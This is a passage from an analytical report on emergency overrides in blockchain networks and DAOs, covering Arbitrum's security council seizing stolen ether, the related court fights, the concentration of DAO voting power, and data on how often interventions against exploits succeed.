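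VeChain objected to being counted among the 16 networks on Bybit's list. It says that the blocklist it introduced in December 2019 was a one-off response to a theft, approved by its community, and that nobody has a standing power to freeze accounts. Elem and Talmon also class that blocklist as a governance decision, which supports VeChain's account of who holds the power. But operators who once refused to process certain addresses could agree to refuse again, so the power may still exist. Operators of networks outside the list could also agree to intervene, as Ethereum's did in the 2016 DAO fork. Bybit's scan mostly indicates how quickly a network could freeze funds and is a poor guide to how many people would have to consent.

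After the Cetus theft, Sui's validators added the thief's addresses to a changeable list and refused transactions from them, which trapped the US$162 million. Validators are the operators who approve transactions, and their weight depends on how many tokens they and their backers have pledged, or staked. Returning the money required the vote because an ordinary transfer still needed the thief's signature. Validators and backers holding 90.9% of the stake supported it.

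That is much stronger backing than the DAO fork's poll had. But many of the voters were validators who had already imposed the freeze, and people who used Sui without staking tokens had no vote.

A newer approach is to block a theft before it happens. Phylax, a security project, lets developers write rules against events that should never occur, such as a healthy loan becoming eligible for forced sale within a single transaction. In January 2026 Linea, another network built on Ethereum, added this system to its sequencer, the software that puts transactions in order. The sequencer simulates each transaction and drops any that would break a rule. The system blocks exactly what the rules forbid, and Elem and Talmon's claim that it produces no false positives is true only in that sense. A badly written rule will block honest users too, and whoever operates the sequencer controls whether it enforces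 the rules.

### Arbitrum's security council

Arbitrum processes transactions on its own network and relies on contracts on Ethereum to hold deposits and pass messages in. Holders of its token, ARB, govern it through Arbitrum DAO and elect a security council, a named committee that can act in an emergency without a full vote. Its twelve members serve in groups called cohorts so that not every seat is up for election at the same time.

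The elections run on smart contracts, which can have bugs. *Offchain Labs Security Council Update* (2025), a review by the security firm Trail of Bits, found that a missing check could let the same nominee into a cohort twice. If nobody noticed, the handover to the new members might fail.

Through a multisig, nine of the council's twelve members can replace Arbitrum's core contracts immediately, while changes made by ordinary vote take effect only after a delay. The DAO's constitution reserves this power for security emergencies, such as a critical vulnerability in the network.

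Some of the council's work fits that description easily. In October 2025 the Arbitrum Foundation, which supports the network, told the council about a bug that had appeared on a test network. *Security Council Emergency Action* (2025) reports that the council finished an upgrade to fix it about two hours later. *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), posted on May 24, describes a repair to a timelock contract that took just under three days from the first warning. Both repairs changed the network's own software and did not affect users' balances.

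### The seizure of the Kelp ether

On April 20, 2026, the council used the same power to take one user's money. Two days earlier, a thief had exploited the bridge of Kelp DAO, which issues rsETH, a token representing ether that its owners have locked up to help secure Ethereum. Travers Smith explains that the bridge relied on a single verifier. The verifier approved a false message, and the thief received 116,500 rsETH, worth about US$292 million, with no ether behind them. The thief used these as collateral to borrow about US$236 million in ether from Aave and other lending programs. About 30,766 ether, worth about US$71 million, ended up at an address on Arbitrum.

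To get it back, the council used the Inbox, an upgradeable contract on Ethereum that passes messages to Arbitrum. Each message includes the sender's address, and Arbitrum's software accepts whatever address the Inbox supplies. The council's own account, *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), describes the procedure:

1. Contributors to Arbitrum prepared a transaction, and the council checked and signed it.
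2. The transaction replaced the Inbox's code with a version containing a new function, `sendUnsignedTransactionOverride`.
3. This function sent a message with the thief's address as the sender and an instruction to transfer 30,765.67 ether. Arbitrum processed it as though the thief had ordered the transfer.
4. The transaction then put the Inbox's old code back.

Steps 2 to 4 were a single operation on Ethereum, so they would all succeed or all fail. The ether went to an address ending in 0DA0, and only a further decision by Arbitrum's governance can move it. Emptying the thief's account also avoided the problem that had occurred on Sonic, where the tokens had stayed within reach of the thief's key.

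The council's post says the seizure took place at 11:26 p.m. in New York on April 21, which is a day late. The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) appeared at 12:26 a.m. on April 21, so the seizure must have happened on the evening of April 20. DailyCoin's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit* gives the date as April 20. The council probably made the error because it was already April 21 in UTC.

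One member of the council said it had acted after "countless hours of debates", and according to Travers Smith, law enforcement had provided input. The council seized about a quarter of the value stolen from Kelp. Later on April 21, Bloomberg's *Hackers Behind $300 Million Crypto Theft Now Laundering Loot* (2026) reported, citing the security firm Cyvers, that about US$175 million had moved into two new wallets and was passing through services that hide its origin. This activity picked up shortly after the council acted. The thieves would presumably have laundered the money anyway, but the seizure may have hurried them.

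### Praise and objections

Most people who replied to the council's post were grateful, including those who criticized the method. One commenter called the council "a feature WE ALL KNOW ABOUT". People who read a governance forum may all know about it, but some users probably don't.

Robby Greenfield, of the website Tokedex, thought the seizure was the right decision, but pointed out that the new function could impersonate any address and that nothing prevents the council from adding it again for another purpose. As an example of what happens without such a council, Greenfield cited Aave, whose governance process was too slow to adjust its lending settings during the same incident, with about US$8 billion exposed to possible forced sales.

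Greenfield is right about what the council could do. Anyone who can replace the Inbox's code can act as any user of the network, and the limits on the council are the need for nine signatures and the wording of the constitution. Another commenter thought the episode showed the value of a narrow emergency power, because the council touched one account, restored the code and left the release to a vote. The council chose to act that narrowly, though its power is broader.

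That wording is open to argument. The fault was in Kelp's bridge, and Arbitrum itself was working normally, so the council had to treat a theft from a third party's application as an emergency for the network. If every large theft qualifies, the council can do much more than repair vulnerabilities, and it needs a way to decide which victims to help.

Several commenters asked for published rules on when the council may take funds, whether the authorities have to ask first, how soon a vote must follow and what the council has to report afterwards. Greenfield also wanted milestones for giving up the power. Travers Smith warned that investigators could trace stolen money to the wrong address, leading the council to take funds from an innocent person, who might then have a claim against both the recipient and the governance bodies.

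Arbitrum isn't unusual in having such powers. According to Basis Desk, L2BEAT finds that 79 of 83 networks built on Ethereum give users no time to withdraw their funds before an upgrade takes effect.

### The fight over who owned the ether

Aave Labs, Kelp and three other organizations proposed that Arbitrum DAO release the ether to help repay the victims. Gerstein (2026), a lawyer for other claimants with unpaid court judgments against North Korea, soon responded in the proposal's forum thread with a restraining notice addressed to the DAO. The three judgments, dated from 2010 to 2016, total about US$877 million before interest, some twelve times the value of the ether.

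TRM Labs attributes the Kelp theft to North Korean hackers. The creditors argued that the ether was therefore North Korean property and that the DAO was holding it for their debtor. Their notice forbade the DAO from transferring the ether and warned that disobeying could be punished as contempt of court.

Such a notice would have achieved little while the thief had the ether, because nobody within a New York court's reach could hand it over. The council's action put the ether under the control of people a court might be able to reach. Travers Smith draws a parallel with Tulip Trading, an English case in which the claimant argued that Bitcoin's developers owed duties to owners of lost or stolen coins. The firm reads such cases as depending on how much control someone has over the code, and a council that has just moved a user's money will find it hard to argue that it has no control.

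Aave LLC, a company that develops the lending program, asked the court to cancel the notice. In *Aave Asks Court to Vacate Restraining Notice Targeting Recovered Kelp DAO Assets*, yyctrader reports that Aave mainly argued that a thief doesn't become the owner of stolen property, so the ether still belonged to the victims. Aave also said the creditors had no admissible evidence that North Korea was behind the theft. If the court kept the notice in place, Aave wanted the creditors to post a bond of at least US$300 million to cover the damage. New York law makes creditors liable for the harm when they restrain property that turns out to belong to someone else.

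The argument about ownership may not be decisive, because the thief obtained the ether as a loan against worthless collateral, which looks more like fraud than simple theft. American law often treats the two differently. A thief gets no title to the goods, but someone who obtains them by fraud can get a voidable title, meaning that they own the goods until the victim cancels the deal. A court would have to decide which rule applies to a loan made by a smart contract.

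The creditors' lawyers had also written that courts have held DAOs like Arbitrum's to be general partnerships. Aave called this "flatly false" and said neither of the cases they cited had reached that conclusion. This matters to ordinary token holders because partners can be personally liable for what a partnership does. Someone who voted to release the ether might have been at risk of contempt.

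In May Judge Margaret Garnett dealt with that risk. *Court Greenlights Arbitrum DAO Vote to Move $71M in Recovered Kelp ETH*, also by yyctrader, reports that she allowed the DAO to vote and to transfer the ether to a wallet controlled by Aave LLC, and shielded everyone who took part. In exchange, Aave LLC agreed to obey the restraining notice as if the creditors had served it on the company directly. Aave could therefore receive the ether but could not yet spend it on the victims. The judge did not decide whether the creditors had any right to it.

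### The second seizure and the vote on Binance's funds

The council used the Inbox again after the Binance theft, taking 8,425.997 ether and about 74.56 million ARB. The Taiwanese outlet 品傳媒, in *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026), gives the time as 8:08 a.m. on October 30 in Hong Kong. Some reports use October 29, the date in New York. The hackers had begun emptying Binance's wallets only about four hours earlier, so the council acted far faster than it had in April. Brooks (2026), in *Arbitrum's $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks*, values the funds it took at US$30 million, less than half a percent of the theft.

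This kind of seizure is easy to miss. Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026) summarizes a technical analysis from Ethereum Magicians, a developers' forum. The council swaps the Inbox's code and restores it within one transaction, so anyone who looks up the contract's code before and after will find the same version. The change appears only in the log of events that the contracts emit. The analysis also warns that on other networks built with Arbitrum's software, a single "chain owner" may control upgrades instead of a council and a DAO.

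Returning the assets requires the same override, this time by vote. On November 5, Binance posted a proposal to change the Inbox's code, move the assets from the holding address to one that Binance chooses, and then change the code back. Binance said it had already covered its customers' losses and would use the money to offset that cost. It estimated that the process would take about 49 days, including a week of discussion, a week for a preliminary poll, two weeks for the binding vote and about 18 days of delay before the transfer.

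The vote counts only if at least half of the ARB delegated for voting takes part. This threshold cannot be lower than 150 million ARB or higher than 450 million. The seized ARB equals about half of the 150 million minimum. Returning it would give Binance a large block of potential votes as well as the money.

To protect those who might be sued, three Binance companies also offered to cover, without limit, the legal costs and losses of the Arbitrum Foundation, the council's members and Offchain Labs, which develops Arbitrum's software. A court order against the transfer would suspend the process. These precautions are sensible after the New York case, but they also mean that the party asking for the money is insuring the people who seized it, an offer that a small theft victim could hardly make.

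The vote passed its quorum on December 2, with 160.6 million ARB in favor, according to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026). Voting was due to close on December 4, with a delay of at least 18 days to follow, so Binance could not receive the assets before December 22 even if the proposal passed. The Abu Dhabi court's six-week deadline runs until January 12. Basis Desk lists the Arbitrum Foundation among those the ruling affects.

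## DAO votes that a smaller group can overrule

Binance needed a vote of token holders to recover its ether from Arbitrum, and DAOs generally claim to settle their important business that way. But a vote is only one stage of a decision. Somebody sets the number of votes a proposal needs, somebody puts the proposal on the ballot, and a person or a program carries out the result. A few people can control one of these stages even if the others are open to everyone.

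### From proposal to execution

Members usually discuss an idea on a forum before putting it to a binding vote, which often requires a minimum number of tokens or the backing of someone who has them. A high threshold keeps out spam, as *Systematizing DAO Governance* explains, but leaves the agenda to wealthy holders and established delegates, who vote on behalf of other holders. A low threshold lets in many junk proposals. *An Empirical Study on Snapshot DAOs* (2022) found that a fair amount of the activity was nonsense in its sample, which Elem and Talmon put at 581 DAOs and 16,246 proposals. It recommends that proposers hold some tokens or complete a tutorial.

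To pass, a proposal needs a quorum, the minimum number of votes for the result to count, and a majority or some larger share of the votes. Whoever can change these rules can decide which proposals pass. In *Understanding Security Issues in the DAO Governance Process*, Ma, Jiang and colleagues describe an organization named "mini dao" in which one admin key controlled both the length of the voting period and the number of tokens a proposer needed. The key's holder could block unwanted proposals by raising the token requirement beyond what proposers could meet.

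How a vote takes effect depends on where it is held. In on-chain voting, the proposal includes the code for the change. If the proposal passes, the governance contract runs that code, usually after a timelock. In off-chain voting, holders vote on a website such as Snapshot, and a developer or a multisig then carries out the result manually. Ma and colleagues note that manual execution gives the developer complete control of the contracts. They excluded off-chain DAOs from their study because the definition of a DAO they follow requires on-chain governance.

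Some DAOs have a guardian or security council that can cancel a proposal after it has passed. This veto protects members from malicious proposals, but it can also stop legitimate ones.

### Who holds the votes

*Systematizing DAO Governance* has the most recent figures on concentration. It began with 7,864 organizations on the voting platform Tally and kept 54 with a working token and reliable market data. The table shows the median DAO as of October 5, 2026. Each figure covers only the DAOs with usable data for it, which ranged from 38 to 52.

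| Measure | Median DAO |
|---|---|
| Largest delegate's share of delegated votes | 42% |
| Five largest delegates' share | 89% |
| Ten largest delegates' share | 98% |
| Delegates needed for half of delegated votes | 2 |
| Delegates needed to meet the quorum | 1 |
| Votes cast, as a share of all tokens | 4.3% |

These shares leave out tokens whose owners have never assigned their votes to anyone, so the largest delegate has far less than 42% of all tokens. A delegate who meets the quorum alone can still be outvoted, but only if other delegates turn up to vote no.

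Of 49 DAOs with usable data, 24 had a quorum that the largest delegate could meet alone. In another 11, the quorum was higher than all the delegated votes combined, so nothing could pass until more holders delegated. The remaining 14 had a reachable quorum that required at least two delegates.

Older measurements also show concentrated voting power. In *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026) used blockchain data from September 2025 to show that the ten largest holders had more than half of the voting power in 39 of 48 DAOs with large treasuries. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) reports that voters who each cast more than 5% of the votes on a proposal control 76.2% of the voting power in decisions. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) uses the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 if everyone has the same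 amount to 1 if one person has everything. The coefficient for voting power was above 0.94 in all five protocols studied and reached 0.99 in Compound, ENS and Uniswap. Thousands of nearly empty accounts can raise a Gini coefficient, though, so the shares of the largest voters are easier to interpret.

Pahari and colleagues also looked for causes. Three-quarters of the DAOs they studied make holders register before they can vote, and in those, on average, only 21% of eligible tokens were registered. Many of the rest were on exchanges or in lending programs, where their owners mostly can't vote with them. In 14 DAOs, more tokens were held in these places than were registered.

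Exchanges could vote with their customers' tokens, but when Binance registered to do so in Uniswap in 2022, it met an outcry, withdrew, and called the registration a mistake. Pahari and colleagues would prefer exchanges to pass the votes on to their customers, as stockbrokers can do with shares.

A safeguard against vote-buying has also concentrated power. Some DAOs give votes only to holders who lock up their tokens, for up to four years at the exchange Curve. None of the DAOs in the study with such a rule had been attacked by someone who bought tokens just to swing a vote. But many holders want the income from locked tokens without the wait, so they hand their tokens to an intermediary, which gives them a tradable substitute and keeps the votes. One intermediary, Convex, now has 53% of the votes in Curve, and another, Aura, has 65% of the votes in Balancer.

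Participation doesn't have to decline. *Democracy for DAOs* (Okutan, Schmid and Pignolet, 2025) covers more than 3,000 proposals over 20 months in 14 DAOs on the Internet Computer, a rival network to Ethereum, and reports steady or rising engagement. Pignolet works for DFINITY, which develops the network, and steady engagement doesn't mean that votes are evenly spread. Still, the result suggests that apathy depends partly on how a platform organizes voting.

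### Powers outside the vote

Spreading votes evenly matters little if someone can bypass the vote. Ma and colleagues checked 3,348 active DAOs on nine blockchains and found 176, about 5%, in which someone other than the governance contract controlled some of its privileged functions. On Tally, which hosts well-known projects such as Uniswap and Compound, the problem affected 87 of 266 DAOs, or about a third.

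Some of these outsiders are probably guardians with a legitimate veto. Ma and colleagues could not distinguish them from people with a back door, because few DAOs explain who their guardians are. Only 13 DAOs had documents that mentioned how a guardian is appointed.

Voters may also approve something other than what they have read, because they see a description of the proposal but the contract runs its code. Of 35,518 proposals, only 3,018 (8.5%) had descriptions that covered everything their code would do. A proposal failed this test if its description left out even one action. Most of the omissions were presumably harmless, but a member who can't read code can't tell which ones were.

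### Arbitrum spends first and asks later

In March 2023 Arbitrum gave its new ARB token to nearly 300,000 users, who were to govern the network. The first proposal, the Arbitrum Foundation's *AIP-1*, stated that token holders could propose, vote on and carry out changes directly. It also provided for a budget of 750 million ARB (about US$1 billion) from which the Foundation could make grants without a full vote.

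With 77% of the vote against Arbitrum's $1 billion proposal, the Arbitrum Foundation revealed that it had already sold some of the tokens, according to The Block's *Arbitrum sells tokens amid 77% disapproval, claims DAO governance 'working as intended'* (2023). Blockworks' *Arbitrum Walks Back $1B Proposal* reports that nearly all of the 750 million tokens had moved to a separate treasury. The Foundation had lent out 40 million and sold 10 million.

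In a forum post, the Arbitrum Foundation said the vote was a "ratification" of decisions it had already made. It called this a chicken-and-egg problem, because a DAO needs a quorum and a security council in place before it can vote on anything. The Foundation also pointed out that similar projects had set up their foundations without asking anyone, and admitted that it should have explained itself better. One of its charts had counted its own tokens as part of the "DAO treasury".

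The argument works for the quorum and the council. It is much weaker for the money, because the Foundation could have left most of the tokens untouched until after the vote. Ratification also means little if the Foundation goes ahead regardless of the result.

In response to the protest, the Foundation agreed to split the proposal into parts, as The Block's *Arbitrum to break up $1 billion proposal after backlash* (2023) reports. Holders then approved Arbitrum DAO's *AIP-1.1*, which barred the Foundation from using the remaining 700 million ARB until holders had approved a budget. A separate proposal to make the Foundation return those tokens failed by 118 million votes to 21 million, according to The Block's *Arbitrum proposal to return 700 million ARB fails by overwhelming majority* (2023).

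Most voters seem to have accepted the funding once it came with conditions. Turnout was about 1.4% of all ARB, though the DAO's own treasury held a large part of the rest. On paper, the DAO can remove the Foundation's directors and overrule its decisions within the limits of Cayman Islands law. These powers are considerable, but ARB holders can use them only after they find out what the Foundation has done.

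### Abracadabra lowers its quorum

Abracadabra is the DeFi project behind the stablecoin Magic Internet Money (MIM), and it once held more than US$6 billion. In September 2026 its managers proposed to close it and pay MIM holders about four cents on the dollar. The proposal got just over 100 million votes in SPELL, the project's voting token, well short of the quorum of 3 billion.

In October they tried again with a quorum of 300 million SPELL, worth about US$26,000. Harrison (2026), in *Abracadabra breaks its DAO to shut down protocol*, found that only two accounts voted. The proposal's author cast 100 million votes. Nearly all of these came from tokens bought mostly with money from a wallet labeled as the project's treasury. The treasury wallet cast the other 296 million votes. Without those votes, the proposal would have missed even the new quorum.

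Only about 1 billion SPELL existed by then, so no vote could have reached the quorum of 3 billion. Nobody could correct the quorum on the project's Snapshot page because the former team members who held its admin keys could not be reached. Snapshot still displays the proposal as rejected, but the managers treat it as passed because the proposal itself declared a new quorum.

That reasoning is circular, because the proposal that set the new quorum needed that quorum to pass. But no valid vote could have changed the old quorum, so the managers had to break the rule or leave the project stuck. The new quorum, 30% of the supply, was still high by the standards of most DAOs.

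The treasury's votes are harder to excuse. Companies don't vote the shares they hold in themselves, and Pahari and colleagues argue that DAO treasuries shouldn't vote either, because whoever controls the treasury would control the result. Of the 48 DAOs they studied, they found one that had let treasury tokens be registered for voting. At Abracadabra, the treasury decided the vote on how to wind up the project. MIM holders, who stood to lose 96% of their money, had no vote unless they also owned SPELL.

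### The Ooki DAO in court

The founders of bZx, a program for trading with borrowed money, saw a legal advantage in giving up control. In August 2021 they transferred control of the program from their company to a DAO, later renamed Ooki. One founder told the community that when regulators asked the company to comply, there would be nothing it could do.

In September 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, announced a US$250,000 settlement with the company and its two founders, and sued the DAO. The charges included offering leveraged trading illegally and failing to check customers' identities. The DAO had no office, so the CFTC delivered the lawsuit through the help chat on the DAO's website and a post in its forum.

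Judge William Orrick accepted that method and ruled that the CFTC could sue the DAO as an unincorporated association, a group of people with a common purpose but no company. Nobody appeared to defend the DAO, so in June 2023 he entered a default judgment that fined it US$643,542, banned it from trading and ordered its website shut down.

The CFTC defined the DAO's members as the token holders who had voted. It held the founders personally liable for the DAO's violations on that basis in the settlement. Under this definition, someone who voted once on a minor matter is a member, while a much larger holder who never voted is not. Commissioner Summer Mersinger dissented, arguing that the definition had no support in the law and would discourage people from taking part in governance.

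The judgment fined the DAO but no individual voter. Because nobody contested the case, it is a weak guide to how a court would treat an ordinary holder who did. It shows that giving the keys to a DAO doesn't necessarily protect a service from regulators, and the founders did not escape liability either.

### THORChain's 53 silent nodes

THORChain is a network for exchanging coins between blockchains. The operators of its nodes, the computers that run the network, can vote to stop trading in a particular coin. The thieves who robbed Bybit in February 2025 used THORChain to turn stolen ether into bitcoin. The operators halted ether trading and then reopened it by 19 votes to 18. No position was recorded for the other 53 of the 90 nodes.

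The winning side had 21% of the nodes, and the halt would have stayed in place if one operator had switched sides. A majority of all nodes would have required 46 votes, and neither side had half that. Under that rule, the outcome would have depended on whether the default was open or halted trading.

### Low turnout as consent

Defenders of DAOs can reply that people who don't vote are content to let others decide. Studying every proposal takes time, and someone with a few dollars' worth of tokens has little reason to do it. They can choose a delegate and switch if they are unhappy. This is a reasonable defense for routine business.

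Silence is less convincing as a sign of consent when the stakes are high. Many holders can't vote while their tokens are on an exchange or in a lending program, so their silence reveals nothing about their views. At THORChain, supporters of the halt and supporters of the reopening could each have claimed that the 53 silent nodes were content with their side. Ma and colleagues describe an extreme case from October 2023, when an attacker proposed to take over the assets of the Synthetify DAO. No member opposed the proposal during the seven-day vote, and the DAO lost US$230,000, which its members had clearly not agreed to. And if voting can make a holder legally responsible for a DAO, as the CFTC maintained, some holders will abstain on their lawyers' advice.

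The other defense is that dissenters can leave. Holders of ordinary tokens can sell easily, although the price may have fallen by the time they hear the news. Holders who locked their tokens have to wait, and those who used an intermediary often have to accept a large discount when they sell the substitute tokens it gave them. Ma and colleagues found one DAO whose documents protect minorities with a "rage quit" procedure, which lets members leave with their share of the treasury.

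*Systematizing DAO Governance* found no clear link between the concentration of power in a DAO and its token's market value or returns. Concentration might lower a token's value if many holders disliked it enough to sell, so the result could mean that holders don't mind. But the main comparison of market values covered only 28 DAOs, too few to detect a moderate effect.

Forking is a weaker remedy for a DAO than it was for Ethereum. When the whole ledger split in 2016, everyone who owned ether had the same balance on both chains. People who copy a DAO's contracts get the code, but the treasury and users' deposits stay with the original. Opponents of the Arbitrum Foundation could have launched a copy of the network within days, but the Foundation would have kept the 750 million ARB.

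## How often overrides are used and how well they work

Elem and Talmon collected 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026, with the date, network, loss and type of attack for each, and looked for cases in which somebody intervened. Their numbers are the fullest on how often people use overrides and how much money this saves, both of which are hard to judge from the thefts that make the news.

### 130 uses in 601 exploits

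The analysis excludes 104 incidents that no pause or freeze could have stopped. Ten were collapses of whole businesses or currencies, such as the exchange FTX and Terra's stablecoin, and these cost US$61.8 billion, more than three times as much as all the other incidents combined. The other 94, with losses of US$7.41 billion, included phishing, bugs in programs that nobody could pause, and rug pulls (thefts by a project's own insiders). Someone used an override in 130, or 22%, of the remaining 601 incidents, which were technical exploits with losses of US$9.6 billion.

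Those 130 cases account for US$7.51 billion in thefts, or 78% of the losses, though only part of that money was saved. The average loss was about US$58 million where someone intervened and US$4.4 million where nobody did. People may make more effort when more money is at stake, or large projects may be more likely to have the keys and staff to respond.

Elem and Talmon counted an exploit as open to intervention if an emergency mechanism could in theory have applied, even if the program didn't have one, so the 22% doesn't measure how often people use the overrides they have. In the other 471 cases, some programs presumably had no override, while others had key holders who noticed too late or decided not to act, but nobody knows how many there were of each. If almost all of the 471 had no override, developers who want to limit thefts should build more of them. If most had one, adding keys would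 achieve little unless someone also watches the program around the clock.

Fewer than 50 incidents account for about 80% of the losses. Elem and Talmon fit a power law to the losses, a curve in which a few very large events outweigh all the small ones. They treat a p-value below 0.001 as confirmation of the fit, but in the test they used, a value that small is normally evidence against it. The losses are clearly concentrated even without the curve, which makes any average unstable. The Binance theft of October 2026 was about two-thirds as large as the losses from all 601 exploits combined.

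### Speed and success

For a closer look, Elem and Talmon chose 52 interventions whose timing and outcome they could verify.

| Who acted | Cases | Median time to contain | Average success | Value protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key holders | 38 | About 30 minutes | 38.0% | US$0.55 billion |
| Committees | 9 | 60 to 90 minutes | 54.4% | US$0.88 billion |
| Votes | 5 | Days to weeks | 87.8% | US$0.17 billion |

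Each case has a success score from 0 to 100, which seems to be the percentage of the money saved. The Sui network, for example, scored 73 for freezing US$162 million of the US$220 million stolen from Cetus.

The times are in the expected order, but they are measured from the first credible alert, and a theft can be well under way or finished by then. At the Ronin bridge, six days passed before anyone noticed that US$625 million was gone. An attacker can also use a flash loan, which is borrowed and repaid within a single transaction, to empty a program before any alert goes out. An override can then protect only the money that is left. When an attacker hit the DeFi project Cork in May 2025, the team paused its remaining markets within about an hour, but the money in the targeted market was already gone.

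Some projects have tried to shorten their response times. In March 2024, Liqwid, a lending program, gave its core team a kill switch that needs one signature and should take effect within 5 to 15 minutes. A separate group of guardians can also pause the program but needs four signatures. Radiant Capital, which relied on a council, took just under two hours from the start of a US$50 million theft in October 2024 to pause its program on every affected network.

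The slower methods had higher success rates, which Elem and Talmon call a paradox. However, the three groups were mostly doing different jobs. Key holders were usually trying to stop a theft in progress, while voters were usually deciding what to do with money that was no longer moving.

The 87.8% is the average score of five votes, not the share of votes that succeeded. The 2016 DAO fork, the Gnosis Chain hard fork and MakerDAO's pause of its USDC swap facility each scored 100, Sui scored 73 and VeChain 66. On Sui and Gnosis Chain, smaller groups had frozen the money before anyone voted. The DAO's own rules had delayed the thief, and MakerDAO was responding to a fall in the price of USDC, not a theft. Elem and Talmon acknowledge that most of these votes were closer to recovery than to containment.

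The average is also based on only five cases. Three more votes that saved nothing would lower it to 55%, about the same as for committees. Such votes may be missing from the data, since there is no intervention to record if a proposal fails or if nobody makes one because the money is gone.

The evidence that committees are a good compromise, or the "sweet spot" as Elem and Talmon call them, comes from only nine cases, and luck may explain much of the amount they protected. Elem and Talmon list the 2021 theft from Poly Network, a bridge, as an example of committee action, but the thief gave back the US$611 million. If that sum is part of the US$0.88 billion counted as protected by committees, more than two-thirds of the total was money the thief decided to return.

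### Narrow and broad overrides

Overrides that affect a few accounts or one feature had an average success of 43.5%, against 40.4% for those that stop a whole application or network. The narrow ones were also slightly faster, with a median time of 90 minutes against 114. Median success was much lower, at 25.8% for narrow overrides and 10.0% for broad ones, because a few nearly complete rescues pull up the averages. At least half of the broad overrides saved a tenth of the money or less.

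Elem and Talmon conclude that narrower overrides do not perform worse. That seems fair, but narrowing a broad override could still make it less effective. People can target particular accounts only once they know which ones belong to the thief, and those may be the easier cases. The comparison also leaves out issuers' freezes of single tokens, which seem to have worked better than either group, since the average across all 52 cases is about 46%.

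A narrow override can be quick and still fail. Sonic froze its attacker's account within two hours, but 78.5% of the funds were lost through the signed permissions that the freeze didn't cover. Flow, another network, did better in December 2025 after someone created counterfeit tokens and stole about US$3.9 million. It restricted 1,060 addresses, fewer than 0.01% of its accounts, and destroyed the counterfeits without rewriting the ledger. These narrower measures depended on the operators first halting the whole network.

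### Uses that involve no exploit

A sample drawn from exploits will miss most other uses of an override, including routine repairs, freezes requested by governments, and changes that key holders made for their own benefit.

Excluding rug pulls skews the results further. Insiders can carry out a rug pull with the same admin keys that others use to stop thieves. Elem and Talmon put thefts that insiders commit with a key in the group of 94 cases they set aside, while thefts stopped with a key can count as successes. This was reasonable because they were asking how well emergency powers contain attacks, but a 38% success rate for key holders can't show whether admin keys do more good than harm.

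In an older count of harmful uses, the research firm Coin Metrics examined all the smart contracts on Ethereum from January 2020 to April 2022. It found 123 instances, or between four and five a month, in which someone had likely used admin keys "for unsavory purposes", according to a summary by OODA Loop. In one, an administrator of the stablecoin Basis Cash destroyed a chunk of its supply without telling users, and also created tokens for the project's treasury. A list of exploits would not normally include this case, because no outsider had attacked Basis Cash.

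The count is useful as history, but deciding what counts as "likely" or "unsavory" takes a lot of judgment, and the summary gives no total for the losses. These 123 bad uses are also not directly comparable with the 130 emergency uses in Elem and Talmon's data, because the two counts cover different periods and networks, and neither is complete.

### Six emergency actions at Arbitrum

The record of a single override can include uses that such samples leave out. Arbitrum's constitution requires its security council to explain each emergency action, and the council's posts and press reports show six since September 2024. The council existed before then and may have acted earlier. The count excludes routine changes of the council's keys, which the Arbitrum Foundation labels non-emergency actions on its forum.

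| Date | What the council did | Purpose | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 25, 2024 | Upgraded the network's software | Repair | A week from notice |
| October 13, 2025 | Changed a software setting | Repair | About two hours from notice |
| April 20, 2026 | Moved ether stolen through Kelp | Seizure | About two days after the theft |
| May 24, 2026 | Blocked a message that could have disabled the DAO's votes | Repair | Almost three days from notice |
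| October 2, 2026 | Stopped new Stylus programs and installed a brake on withdrawals | Precaution | No notice time published |
| October 29, 2026 | Moved assets stolen from Binance | Seizure | About four hours after the theft began |

Three of the council's six overrides were repairs, two were seizures and one was a precautionary restriction. Four took place in 2026, so the council is using its power more often. All six were slower than the median of 60 to 90 minutes for committees, though the repairs mostly didn't need to be that fast.

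In September 2024, for example, the Arbitrum Security Council delayed a fix for two flaws in Stylus, a feature that lets developers write smart contracts as WebAssembly programs as well as in Ethereum's own format. One flaw would have let an attacker crash every computer running the network. The council's *Security Council Emergency Action Transparency Report* (2024) explains that enough members had signed by September 22, but the council waited three days so that operators could install the new software. At first it kept the source code private and didn't mention that the update was a security fix, because an attacker could have used that information to find the flaws. This was sensible, but it meant that token holders could judge the action only afterwards.

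The repair of May 2026 protected the DAO's own power. Arbitrum's bridge delivers the DAO's decisions to a timelock contract on Ethereum, and a flaw would have let anyone make the bridge give up its permission to do so. The council's post, *Security Council Emergency Action*, acknowledges that the damage would have been reversible. The harmful message would also have waited seven days in a queue, where the council could have canceled it.

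That can count as an emergency because the alternative was an ordinary vote on a change to the core contracts, which takes about 49 days. According to the timetable on Goverland (2026), a website for DAO votes, 21 of those days are fixed waiting periods before and after the vote. If someone had sent the message, it would have taken effect well before token holders could stop it.

### A restriction with no end date

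The precaution of October 2 is harder to classify. *아비트럼, AI 공격 우려에 스타일러스 신규 활성화 차단…기존 계약은 그대로 작동* (채, 2026) reports that the council was worried about attackers who were using AI tools to write malicious WebAssembly programs without the usual software for producing them. The known bugs could slow or stop the network, but nobody had found an attack that could steal funds. The council let existing Stylus programs keep running and blocked new ones by raising the activation fee to 2⁶⁴ − 1 units of gas, the network's unit for charging for computation. Activation is still possible in theory, but nobody could afford the fee.

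On the same day, the council installed a guard on the system that settles disputes about Arbitrum's records. If that system accepts two contradictory answers, the guard stops settlement on Ethereum, and pending withdrawals must wait until the council fixes the problem. Arbitrum's *Security audit reports* dates an outside audit of the guard to September 15, more than two weeks before the council installed it. The council had therefore planned this part of the action, although announcing it early might have alerted attackers.

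Arbitrum's *Notices* describes the block on new Stylus programs as temporary, but I found no announced end date. The list of audits includes one from November 6 for a "Stylus Permissioned Deployer", a name that suggests activation may resume only for approved developers.

Elem and Talmon point out that governments have trouble giving up emergency powers too. Israel has renewed its state of emergency repeatedly since 1948, partly because other laws came to depend on it. Two months is much shorter, but an end date would have forced the council or the DAO to decide whether the restriction was still necessary.

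### Putting a price on an override

Elem and Talmon also offer a formula for choosing among overrides before anything has gone wrong. For each design, the expected cost is

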